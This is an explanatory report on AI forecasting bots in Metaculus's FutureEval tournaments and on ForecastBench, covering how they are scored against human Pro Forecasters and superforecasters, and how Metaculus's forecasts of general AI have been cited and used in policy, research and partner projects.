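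A METR researcher also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher wrote that forecasts made on January 14, 2026, about AI's programming ability in the coming year already seemed much too conservative a month later.

Forecasters can also misjudge what companies will publish, an error that has little to do with how fast AI improves. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the survey's median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected labs to avoid reporting high scores because these might bring more scrutiny.

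Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there, but notes that some experts don't see a problem. One argument for their view is that the errors are related. The same surge in AI progress probably raised FrontierMath scores, lengthened the tasks AI could do and increased revenue, so many errors may amount to one or two surprises. This argument is less convincing if forecasters have underestimated AI every year, as Alexander says, but they mostly overestimated it on Metaculus's benchmark questions for 2025.

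## The tournaments between AI bots and human forecasters

The tournaments that Open Philanthropy funded in May 2024 began that July as AI Benchmarking and are now part of FutureEval. Their questions cover 17 subjects, including AI. Bots also predict, for example, Tesla's quarterly deliveries and the price of gasoline.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes two kinds of test. Metaculus gives the major AI models the same prompt on most of the open questions on its site and ranks the models as the questions resolve. It also holds tournaments for bots from outside developers, with $175,000 in prizes a year. The main tournament runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes each time. A smaller one, MiniBench, pays $1,000 every two weeks. Metaculus uses donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to help entrants pay for AI models. Those companies make many of the models Metaculus ranks, but fixed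 scoring rules leave little room for favoritism.

The tournaments use questions whose answers aren't yet known. Many researchers instead test AI on past questions, which is faster, but a model may have seen the answer in training or may find it in a search. On past questions, a system called the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), against a median of 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers acknowledged that some search results (1.65%, by their measure) revealed information from after the forecast date. Metaculus considers this the most careful of the published claims that AI has matched superforecasters, but not conclusive.

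### The Spring 2026 tournament

From January to April 2026, 173 bots competed, 111 of them from outside developers. Metaculus posted 327 questions and annulled 30, which left 297 to score. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. Just over half of the questions were binary, and the rest were numeric or multiple choice.

Ten Pro Forecasters answered a random sample of 100 of these questions, and Metaculus could score 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so the bots couldn't copy them. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of the three days, so they may have had slightly more recent news than a Pro who didn't update an early forecast.

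Metaculus then chose ten bots to face the ten Pros, taking those with the highest total peer scores on the 198 scored questions that the Pros had not answered. Using the 99 shared questions instead would have favored bots that were lucky on those questions and made the team look better than it was. The Pros had likewise earned their places on earlier questions.

Each team's forecast on a binary question was the median of its members' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus took the median for each option and rescaled the medians to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, it averaged the members' distributions.

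### How the head-to-head score works

If a binary question resolves Yes, the bot team's score is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)

If the question resolves No, the same formula uses the probabilities the two teams gave to No. Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

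Over many questions like this one, the bots' average score depends on the true chance of the event. If it is 70%, as the Pros forecast, the bots average about −2. At 65% the teams tie, and at 60% the bots average about +2. An average of −20 over a whole tournament means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, while an average of −1 means they gave it 99% as much.

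### Results since 2024

Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported the latest result on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The bot team was 0.26 points behind the Pros. The p-value in the table is the chance that two equally accurate teams would have a gap at least this large in either direction.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
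| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 | 0.935 |

Metaculus gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring 2026, doubled here to match the others. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value and assumes about as many shared questions as in spring. Metaculus gives no score against Pros for its fall 2025 tournament.

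During the first year, the bots seemed to fall further behind. Metaculus suggested that this was partly because it had added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025. In the second quarter of that year, the bot team scored −14.8 on binary questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple choice. The Pros had also improved, and those Metaculus asked attributed this more to learning to work as a team than to AI tools. The bots were probably improving too, since a Metaculus bot that ran GPT-4o throughout, with only small changes to its prompt, fell from 4th of 55 bots to 82nd of 96 as newer models joined.

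By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. The change since the second quarter of 2025 is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. The bots' scores also varied less than half as much from question to question, so the two teams' forecasts must have become much more alike. Outcomes were, if anything, less one-sided than before, since a third of the binary questions resolved Yes in spring 2026, compared with a fifth in the earlier tournament. This suggests that the forecasts didn't become more alike just because the questions were easier, though everyone gives similar answers to easy questions.

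Neither of the 2026 results shows which team is better. Both are consistent with a true lead of three points for the Pros, and also with a small lead for the bots. If scores kept varying as much as they did in spring, a lead of 1.25 points would need about 800 shared questions, not 99, to reach the usual threshold of significance. The one-point change between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

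In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This happens when one team is slightly too confident and the other slightly too cautious. In the example above, if the true chance is 65%, the Pros win about two-thirds of the questions, but the average score is zero. So the number of wins is poor evidence that the Pros were more accurate.

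Individual Pros still do better than individual bots, but their lead has shrunk. All ten Pros beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025. Nine did so in spring 2026 and four in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. With so many bots in the ranking, a few will place high or low by luck.

The Pros lead individually, but the teams are level. This is probably because each Pro has already seen what the others think, so combining their forecasts adds little. The bots work separately, so taking the median of their forecasts cancels more of their errors. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

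The bots did best on numeric questions in spring, where they led the Pros by 3.47 points. There were fewer than 30 such questions, and the bots have some advantages on them that have little to do with judgment. Metaculus's system rejects the very worst numeric forecasts, so bots don't lose points for them, though the website also prevents people from entering such forecasts. Some developers also noticed that certain answers could only be whole numbers, and had their bots put all the probability in spikes on those values. People would have to draw each spike by hand. When Metaculus discovers such a question, it converts it to a format in which the trick doesn't help.

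### What made the bots better

Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots with the same prompt of about 30 lines, and most differ only in the AI model they use. Each bot searches for news, makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The best of these simple bots placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments, so using a new model was nearly enough to win. In spring 2026, the best one, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173.

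In fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using the latest models. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that once everyone has a frontier model, the scaffolding makes a much larger difference. Scaffolding is the program around a model that controls what the model looks up, when it checks its work and how it combines its answers.

That season, the top five bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to around nine months of model progress, though the same figures give a range of six to twelve months. These figures probably overstate the benefit of scaffolding a little, because the five bots were picked for their high scores and some of them must have been lucky.

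Letting a model reason for longer also seems to help. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models with both standard and extra reasoning, and all eight scored higher with extra reasoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning and 4.6 without. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of this happening for all eight would be 1 in 256, though the pairs aren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. A year earlier the evidence was mixed, and OpenAI's o3 model did worse with more reasoning.

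The choice of search service hardly matters. Metaculus tested the same DeepSeek model with eleven different search setups, and the best ones scored too closely to rank. Using several sources seems more useful. In the fall 2025 survey, the number of sources had a correlation of 0.42 with a bot's total score, and prize winners used 1.75 on average, while the others used one. Careful developers may use more sources and also do other things that raise their scores, but the hours developers reported spending had almost no correlation with the score (0.08), so effort alone doesn't explain the pattern.

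Most winners (86%) also had their bots make several forecasts and combine them. Combining forecasts from different bots works too, as long as the bots are good. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten.

Developers can also correct a bot's probabilities using its past results. In Platt scaling, a standard method, they fit a curve that raises or lowers the bot's probabilities to match how often events happened. When Metaculus tried this on forecasts from early 2025, the average Brier score on binary questions improved by 0.016.

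Much of this evidence comes from surveys and is fairly weak. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers 48 bots from the spring 2026 tournament. After correcting for having tested 33 features, Metaculus found that none was significantly linked to performance. The strongest link was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast.

### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup, held three times a year, is the site's most popular tournament for people. Bots can enter, but Metaculus doesn't award them prizes. One of its own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring 2026 Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so its overall rank makes its performance look better than it was.

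Bots with more scaffolding did much better. Two people took the top two places in the Spring Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup on August 20, while it was still running. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621. De Neufville works with Preseen but compared such placings to exhibition results.

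The Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, but one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Bots can update their forecasts at any hour, which helps when scores depend on the whole time a question is open. They can also take the Community Prediction into account once Metaculus reveals it, whereas bots in FutureEval can't see the Pros' forecasts.

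### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a separate benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. The p-value for a test of equal accuracy was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. As with FutureEval's 2026 results, these tests found no statistically significant difference, but that does not establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

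A program writes half of ForecastBench's questions from templates, using data series such as stock prices and weather records. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that the market questions are in some ways the better test, because they often require judgment about unusual events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these questions.

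| | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human side | Team of ten Pros | Anyone who enters, ranked individually | Median of superforecasters, last polled in 2024 |
| Questions | Binary, numeric and multiple choice | About 50 per season | Binary only |
| Can AI systems see human forecasts? | No | Yes, once the Community Prediction is visible | Yes, market prices on half the questions |
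| AI result in 2026 | Level with the Pros | Third in spring, first partway through summer | Level with superforecasters |

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they usually discuss their forecasts and update them often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that its statistical method for comparing forecasts from different years grows less reliable over time. The institute planned to poll superforecasters again in fall 2026.

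The market prices are a more serious problem. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market scores, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore have beaten most of them, so a high rank on market questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast on its own.

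FutureEval avoids both problems, since its Pros are active in the same season as the bots and their forecasts are hidden. Its weakness is the small number of shared questions. Both projects found AI systems and skilled people too close to separate in 2026. Their agreement is some evidence for this result, since they could easily have reached different conclusions.

### Short questions and long ones

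Every question in the spring tournament resolved by May 2026, at most a few months after the bots answered it. Good Judgment praises Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date, but says that questions that resolve so soon necessarily limit the conclusions.

This limit matters especially for forecasts about AI. A bot that searches quickly and reads the latest figures will do well at predicting next month's gasoline price. That ability helps less in predicting when general AI will arrive, because no recent figure comes close to settling the question and forecasters have to weigh arguments. The Pros have the same problem, since their records also come from questions that have already resolved. Readers can't infer from a tie on short-term questions which team to trust about 2040, or whether either deserves much trust.

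Some habits that help with short-term questions could make longer-term forecasts less accurate. For example, Metaculus prompts its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo. That is sensible when two-thirds of binary questions resolve No, but it could lead the bots to underestimate several years of AI progress, as the superforecasters did in Todd's comparison.

People are using bots for distant questions anyway. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring, but all three may be relying on the same assumptions. The bots also put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, who supports such a treaty, rejected these figures and thought the question was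 probably outside what bots are good at, but admitted that this was "a bad look" when complaining in the same essay about people ignoring good forecasts.

### When will simple bots pass the Pros?

In May 2026 Metaculus fitted a straight line to the scores of its simple bots and projected that they would beat the Pros around June 2027. The best model was about 16 peer-score points behind. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, closing that gap would take almost 18 months, which gives June 2027 if counted from around the beginning of 2026. Metaculus probably counted this way, because it plots models by release date.

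That month, Metaculus also wrote that the Pros had led by a large margin in every season. The spring tournament had already closed, but its results weren't out until September 2, when Wilson (2026) published them in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In the meantime, Good Judgment had cited the large margin as evidence that people were still ahead.

The spring and summer results don't test the projection directly, because it was for simple bots, while the bot team consists of the best entries, most of which use scaffolding. If scaffolding puts bots nine months ahead, the projection implies that the best bots would match the human forecasters around September 2026. They were roughly level in summer and possibly as early as spring, so the projection looks slightly too slow for them. Astral Codex Ten used the same data in July and expected parity in about six months, which also looks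 too late.

June 2027 is still plausible for simple bots. None of them made the top 20 in Metaculus's combined spring ranking of Pros and bots, so they had to improve a good deal. The available summer results don't cover them separately.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar projection for ForecastBench in October 2025. It expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Its July 2026 announcement came four months before the central date and within the interval.

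Metaculus users have also forecast the contest. On the question *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament beat the* (2024), 42 forecasters gave a 19% chance that a winning bot would beat the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025, and none did. On *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?*, 207 forecasters now put the chance of an AI win at 98%. A single victory resolves that question Yes, so an AI that was only as good as the Pros would probably win by luck within a few seasons.

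A lasting lead for the bots is less certain. The Pros use AI too, so progress in AI also improves human forecasts. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have also predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off near zero. The scores have been near zero for two seasons, but that is too short a time to tell whether the bots have reached a limit or are still improving and happen to be level with the Pros for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should be decisive within two years.

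## Who used the AI forecasts, and for what

Many writers have cited Metaculus's AI forecasts, a few researchers have used them in calculations, and several organizations have worked with Metaculus to produce more. There is no public example of a government, company or funder changing a decision about AI because of one of these forecasts, which would be the strongest evidence of use.

### Citations in government papers, research and the press

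The clearest government citation is in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the UK government's science office wrote around the time of the AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. The paper notes that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068, and that some public surveys and prediction platforms forecast AGI "much sooner". For the platforms, a footnote cites Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, accessed in October 2023, without giving the predicted date.

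This comparison is a little unfair, because human-level AI is much harder to achieve than the four fairly modest tests in that question. But the claim would also have held for Metaculus's harder question, whose median in mid-2023 was October 2031, still well before 2040.

The rest of the paper doesn't depend on the citation. The experts officials consulted gave dates for AGI from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never arrive. Officials concluded that focusing on AGI may not be productive, since a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it. They instead planned around five scenarios for 2030. They also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that is often wrong about technological progress and can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise.

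The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, a companion paper for the summit, also discusses when human-level AI might arrive. It relies on surveys of researchers and on models of computing trends, and does not use Metaculus.

That paper does cite Epoch AI. *Powerful Predictions*, a blogger's survey of who uses AI forecasts, found two more policy documents that cite Epoch: the European Union's answers to questions about its AI Act and the Dutch government's vision for generative AI. The blogger thought Epoch's research might have informed the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, which depends on the computing power used in training. Officials probably find Epoch's measurements more useful than a crowd's date for AGI because they can check the measurements and write them into a rule. No parliamentary or international report on AI is known to have used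 Metaculus in a comparable way, although officials may read forecasts that they don't cite.

Some academic citations are just as slight. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) calls Metaculus a "famous prediction engine" in a passage on when transformative AI might arrive, but gives none of its forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* uses Metaculus's forecasts more carefully, explaining that its tournament's question was harder to satisfy than Metaculus's weak question and easier than the strong one. Readers need an ordering like this to compare dates from different sources.

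AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, aimed at the general public, arranges median forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold by date. Its entries range from an AI-generated Coca-Cola Christmas advertisement to mainstream brain-computer interfaces. AI Digest warns readers not to treat the specific months or years as definitive.

News organizations have also used the forecasts. Dempsey reported that in 2022 Metaculus worked with the physicist Max Tegmark and his team at Improve the News to embed forecasts in more than 800 articles. She also listed "cameo appearances" in outlets including The Atlantic, the Washington Post, BBC News, the Financial Times and El País. She didn't say how many of these were about AI, and her letter also discussed Ukraine and mpox at length. Some coverage has focused on the forecast dates for general AI. In 2023 The Decoder compared medians from several years, and in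 2026 Blockchain.News reported Mollick's complaints about the weak question.

### A forecast inside an economic model

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) used the Metaculus forecast for general AI to estimate how the prospect of AI might affect interest rates today. Its model extends *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which argued that people who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher interest. Maresca added a reason to save more: if AI will take over all work and the rich will control most of the AI, people benefit from building up wealth before it arrives.

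The calculation starts with the chance that transformative AI arrives in each future year. Maresca took one set of probabilities from Metaculus and another from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at Open Philanthropy. The two sources are not entirely independent, since Open Philanthropy was Metaculus's largest funder. Maresca smoothed the probabilities by fitting a curve, assuming that transformative AI needs an uncertain number of breakthroughs and that one could occur in any month. The curve ends after 60 years, and Maresca assigned any remaining probability to transformative AI never arriving.

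When AI arrives in the model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces all human labor. Each household then controls some of the AI labor, depending on its wealth. If all other households have average wealth, a household's holding, as a multiple of the average, is

AI labor = (own wealth / average wealth)^λ

With λ at 0, everyone gets the same amount. With λ at 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and with λ at 2 it gets 21% more.

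Before AI arrives, households decide each year how much to save, knowing the chance p that it will arrive the next year. Maresca solved the model backward from the distant future to find savings that no household would want to change. In simplified form, the one-year interest rate is then

interest rate ≈ return on capital + p × λ × V

where V is the value of the AI labor that an extra unit of capital would win. In the model, only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labor, so people who lend their money give up this advantage and want a higher interest rate in return. All households save more for the same reason, so none of them gets ahead, and they consume less in the meantime.

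Maresca's results for the first year show how much the forecast matters:

| Interest rate | With Metaculus's forecast | With Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-year, no competition for AI labor (λ = 0) | 3.07% | 3.05% |
| One-year, shares proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 16.34% | 9.85% |
| 30-year, no competition (λ = 0) | 5.66% | 7.21% |
| 30-year, shares proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 12.47% | 12.22% |

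The choice of forecast hardly affects the one-year rate unless there is competition for AI labor. In that case, Metaculus's forecast adds about 13 percentage points to the rate and Cotra's adds about 7, because Metaculus users gave AI a higher chance of arriving within a few years.

Without competition, the Metaculus forecast gives a lower 30-year rate than Cotra's, even though it puts more probability on the next few years. A payment in 30 years is worth most if people are still fairly poor by then, which in this model means that AI hasn't arrived. The Metaculus forecast probably gives a higher chance of AI arriving very late or never, which would lower the rate. The model needs the whole distribution because someone who knew only the median dates could easily guess that the Metaculus rate would be higher.

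The main conclusion doesn't depend on Metaculus, since one-year rates also more than triple with Cotra's forecast. The assumption about λ matters more than the choice of forecast, although raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only about two percentage points to the one-year rate with the Metaculus forecast.

The 16% is hard to take literally because the Metaculus question covers only a system that passes four tests, while Maresca used its dates for a technology that replaces all workers and raises growth to 30%. Forecasters on another Metaculus question expected the first year of 25% world growth to come more than three years after AGI. Moving the dates back by that much would reduce the chance of arrival next year, which would lower the one-year rate.

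The forecast was also unstable. Its median date for general AI slipped by more than three years between late February 2025, just after Maresca's paper appeared, and June. With the June forecast, the model would probably have given a lower one-year rate, even though AI had not become less capable.

Maresca called such forecasts inherently speculative and pointed out that most households don't share the views of people who follow AI closely. In the model, households save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admitted was extreme. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

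Chow and colleagues proposed the reverse calculation, using long-term interest rates to infer when investors expect transformative AI. Their review of existing forecasts covers Cotra's work and surveys of AI researchers and economists, but not Metaculus. If their method works, the bond market is a competing source of AI forecasts in which people have money at stake.

Erdil also used a Metaculus forecast in a calculation in his essay on growth after AGI, but he wrote the essay for a Metaculus contest, so it is weak evidence of demand from outside Metaculus.

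### Questions as test data

Researchers also use Metaculus's questions without relying on its forecasts. Testing a language model's forecasting requires many clearly worded questions whose answers became known after the model's training ended. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Metaculus.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the second half of 2024. The questions came from the first two seasons of Metaculus's bot tournaments, which Open Philanthropy had funded. For each question, Lu gave the models summaries of 30 news articles, had each model make five separate forecasts, and took the median.

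OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135. GPT-4o mini did worst, with 0.274, which is worse than always answering 50%. Metaculus had paid expert forecasters to answer 157 of the 334 questions in the main set and 41 of the other 130. Lu found that these forecasters were significantly more accurate than the best models.

Lu was right to describe the best models as only "ostensibly" better than an ordinary human crowd. The crowd's score of 0.149 came from another study with different questions, and a third study had found a crowd score of 0.121, which would put o3 behind the crowd. The comparison with the experts is much more informative because Metaculus had collected their forecasts on some of the same questions.

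Lu also tested whether models forecast better when asked indirectly, by having them write a scene in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event on the day the question resolves. Most models did worse this way. For example, o3's score rose from 0.135 to 0.199 (lower is better).

Lu also checked for leaks. For the main set of questions, Lu collected the news articles after the events and filtered them by date, which risks letting in later information. For the other 130 questions, Lu collected the articles when each question opened. The models did about equally well on both sets, so the date filter probably worked.

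Research like this is among the better-documented results of the 2024 tournament grant, but readers can learn little from it about Metaculus's forecasts of AI. Lu's main set included more than 80 questions on politics and more than 80 on economics, including some on presidential debates and inflation.

### Projects with partners

On its page for prospective partners, Metaculus offers to help organizations "make better decisions by forecasting what matters". It also says on its home page, *Forecasting for a complex world*, that partners use its forecasts to gain insight into decisions.

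At least three of Metaculus's partnerships were about AI. The first, in 2022, was with the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. According to Dempsey, the two organizations looked for points of intervention in the US-China nuclear relationship, especially as both countries bring AI into the systems that command nuclear forces. The resulting report combined the views of nuclear and policy experts with those of Pro Forecasters.

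In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop to begin identifying the policies that would most reduce the existential risk from AI. Each team included technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster. The organizers listed about twenty important indicators, matched them with possible actions by governments and leading labs, and wrote forecasting questions about them.

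This is the closest Metaculus came to asking which AI policies would work. But only about 20 people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question, so a single person could noticeably shift the median. Metaculus and FLI said the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning they could change easily, and said readers should not treat them as fully authoritative.

In October 2024, Metaculus and Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, held *Threshold 2030*, a two-day conference in Boston. About 30 economists and AI policy experts considered three scenarios for 2030, from modest improvements in current systems to agents that outperform people at all cognitive work. They traced possible economic effects, made forecasts and debated the results. The aim was to understand how economists think about AI, and no particular decision depended on the outcome.

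The Future of Life Institute co-organized the 2023 workshop and paid for the 2024 conference. Because Aguirre co-founded both the institute and Metaculus, these two projects are weak evidence that outside organizations want Metaculus's AI forecasts. None of the three partners has publicly named a decision it made differently afterward.

Neither of the two case studies on Metaculus's partner page is mainly about AI. In one, Pro Forecasters predicted 30 of Our World in Data's measures of human progress over periods of up to a century. They expected AI to drive much of the growth in productivity, but the project was for general readers rather than decision-makers.

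Metaculus produced the other report, on the budgets of two US science agencies, for Coefficient Giving's Abundance & Growth Fund in September 2025. The funder was still commissioning work from Metaculus more than a year after its last listed grant, though this work was about science funding rather than AI. The forecasters expected Congress to avoid deep cuts. Metaculus explains why scientists and policymakers might care about this, but not how the fund used the forecasts.

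### What the funder hoped for

Open Philanthropy hoped its platform grants would help people and organizations working on AI and biosecurity "to make better decisions". Neither Open Philanthropy nor Metaculus has published an example of this, such as a grantee dropping a project or Open Philanthropy increasing a grant because the forecast for AGI had moved closer.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, said it had found forecasting useful for its own decisions, because staff often predict the outcomes of grants they approve. Tereick added that its forecasting team managed these internal forecasts, provided forecasting services to staff, and had published a report on the forecasts' accuracy. But a funder can track the accuracy of its staff's predictions without a public platform, so this internal use doesn't show that the Metaculus grants were worthwhile.

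Prieto's analysis of the Forecasting AI Progress tournament is Open Philanthropy's best-documented use of Metaculus's AI forecasts. It assessed how far the funder could trust them, but there is no public record of what the funder did with the findings. *Powerful Predictions* reports no public use of a long list of AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, though the funder may have used the list internally.

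Tereick wrote in February 2024 that the funder was still uncertain which kinds of forecasting projects were most promising. By then, the funder had made two of its three platform grants. Its uncertainty was reasonable for a new program, but it suggests that those grants had not settled the question. The funder made the third grant two months later.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that after so much spending, donors should be able to name forecasts that led to demonstrably better decisions. In the comments, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions, but that most details were confidential. The institute shares its examples with funders, who judge their value. The reply is plausible, since companies and security agencies rarely explain their choices in public, but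 outsiders cannot check it.

The chief executive did give one public example, from a tournament that the institute ran. Forecasters in it expected most existing AI benchmarks to be nearly solved within a few years. According to the chief executive, this helped inspire Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The forecasts were not Metaculus's, however. Another commenter objected that such examples don't show whether the influence was good or bad.

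The chief executive also argued that forecasts of AI's arrival affect many people's careers, citing the *AI 2027* scenario, a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, advice from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and a survey of AI researchers. Metaculus's dates may well have had similar effects, since they are easy to find and many people in AI safety know them, but nobody has measured this. A lawyer wrote in the same debate that being one of the best Metaculus forecasters had led to work with Epoch AI.

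### Politicians and people in AI safety

Alexander thinks politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts, but effective altruists and rationalists are easy. (Rationalists are an online community interested in clear thinking, probability and AI risk.) Many of these people work on AI safety, so he thinks good forecasts about AI could quickly inform grants and policy work in that field.

Experience in US intelligence supports the first half of this view. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two government forecasting efforts, one of them a tournament run by the Director of National Intelligence. The study found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts. Both efforts were inside the government, so Metaculus could hardly expect to do better from outside.

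*Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes cases in which decision-makers in effective altruism seemed interested in crowd forecasts but didn't get useful ones. If such cases are common, interest from decision-makers isn't enough. Forecasters also have to spend time on the questions that matter to a decision, and platforms have to reward them for it.

The post lists Metaculus's COVID forecasts for El Paso, Texas, as a potential success because the local government reportedly found them useful. A city in an epidemic has to make decisions within weeks, and forecasts of local conditions are directly relevant to them. A minister or grantmaker can't work out what to do from a median date for AGI. The date might be a reason to spend faster on safety research, but so might many other things, and a reader who already expects AGI soon will learn little from it.

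Conditional forecasts would help more. They estimate, for example, how likely an AI accident is if a country passes a certain law and if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive considers these the most useful forecasts for policymakers, who also tend to want them from recognized experts instead of an online crowd. The institute collects such forecasts, so this argument favors its own approach, but the UK officials' complaint about narrow expertise suggests the concern is real.

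AI forecasters could make conditional forecasts much cheaper. According to Alexander, several companies already offer them, but when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If governments pass AI laws only after risks have started to rise, accidents could be more common where a law exists, even if the law reduces them.
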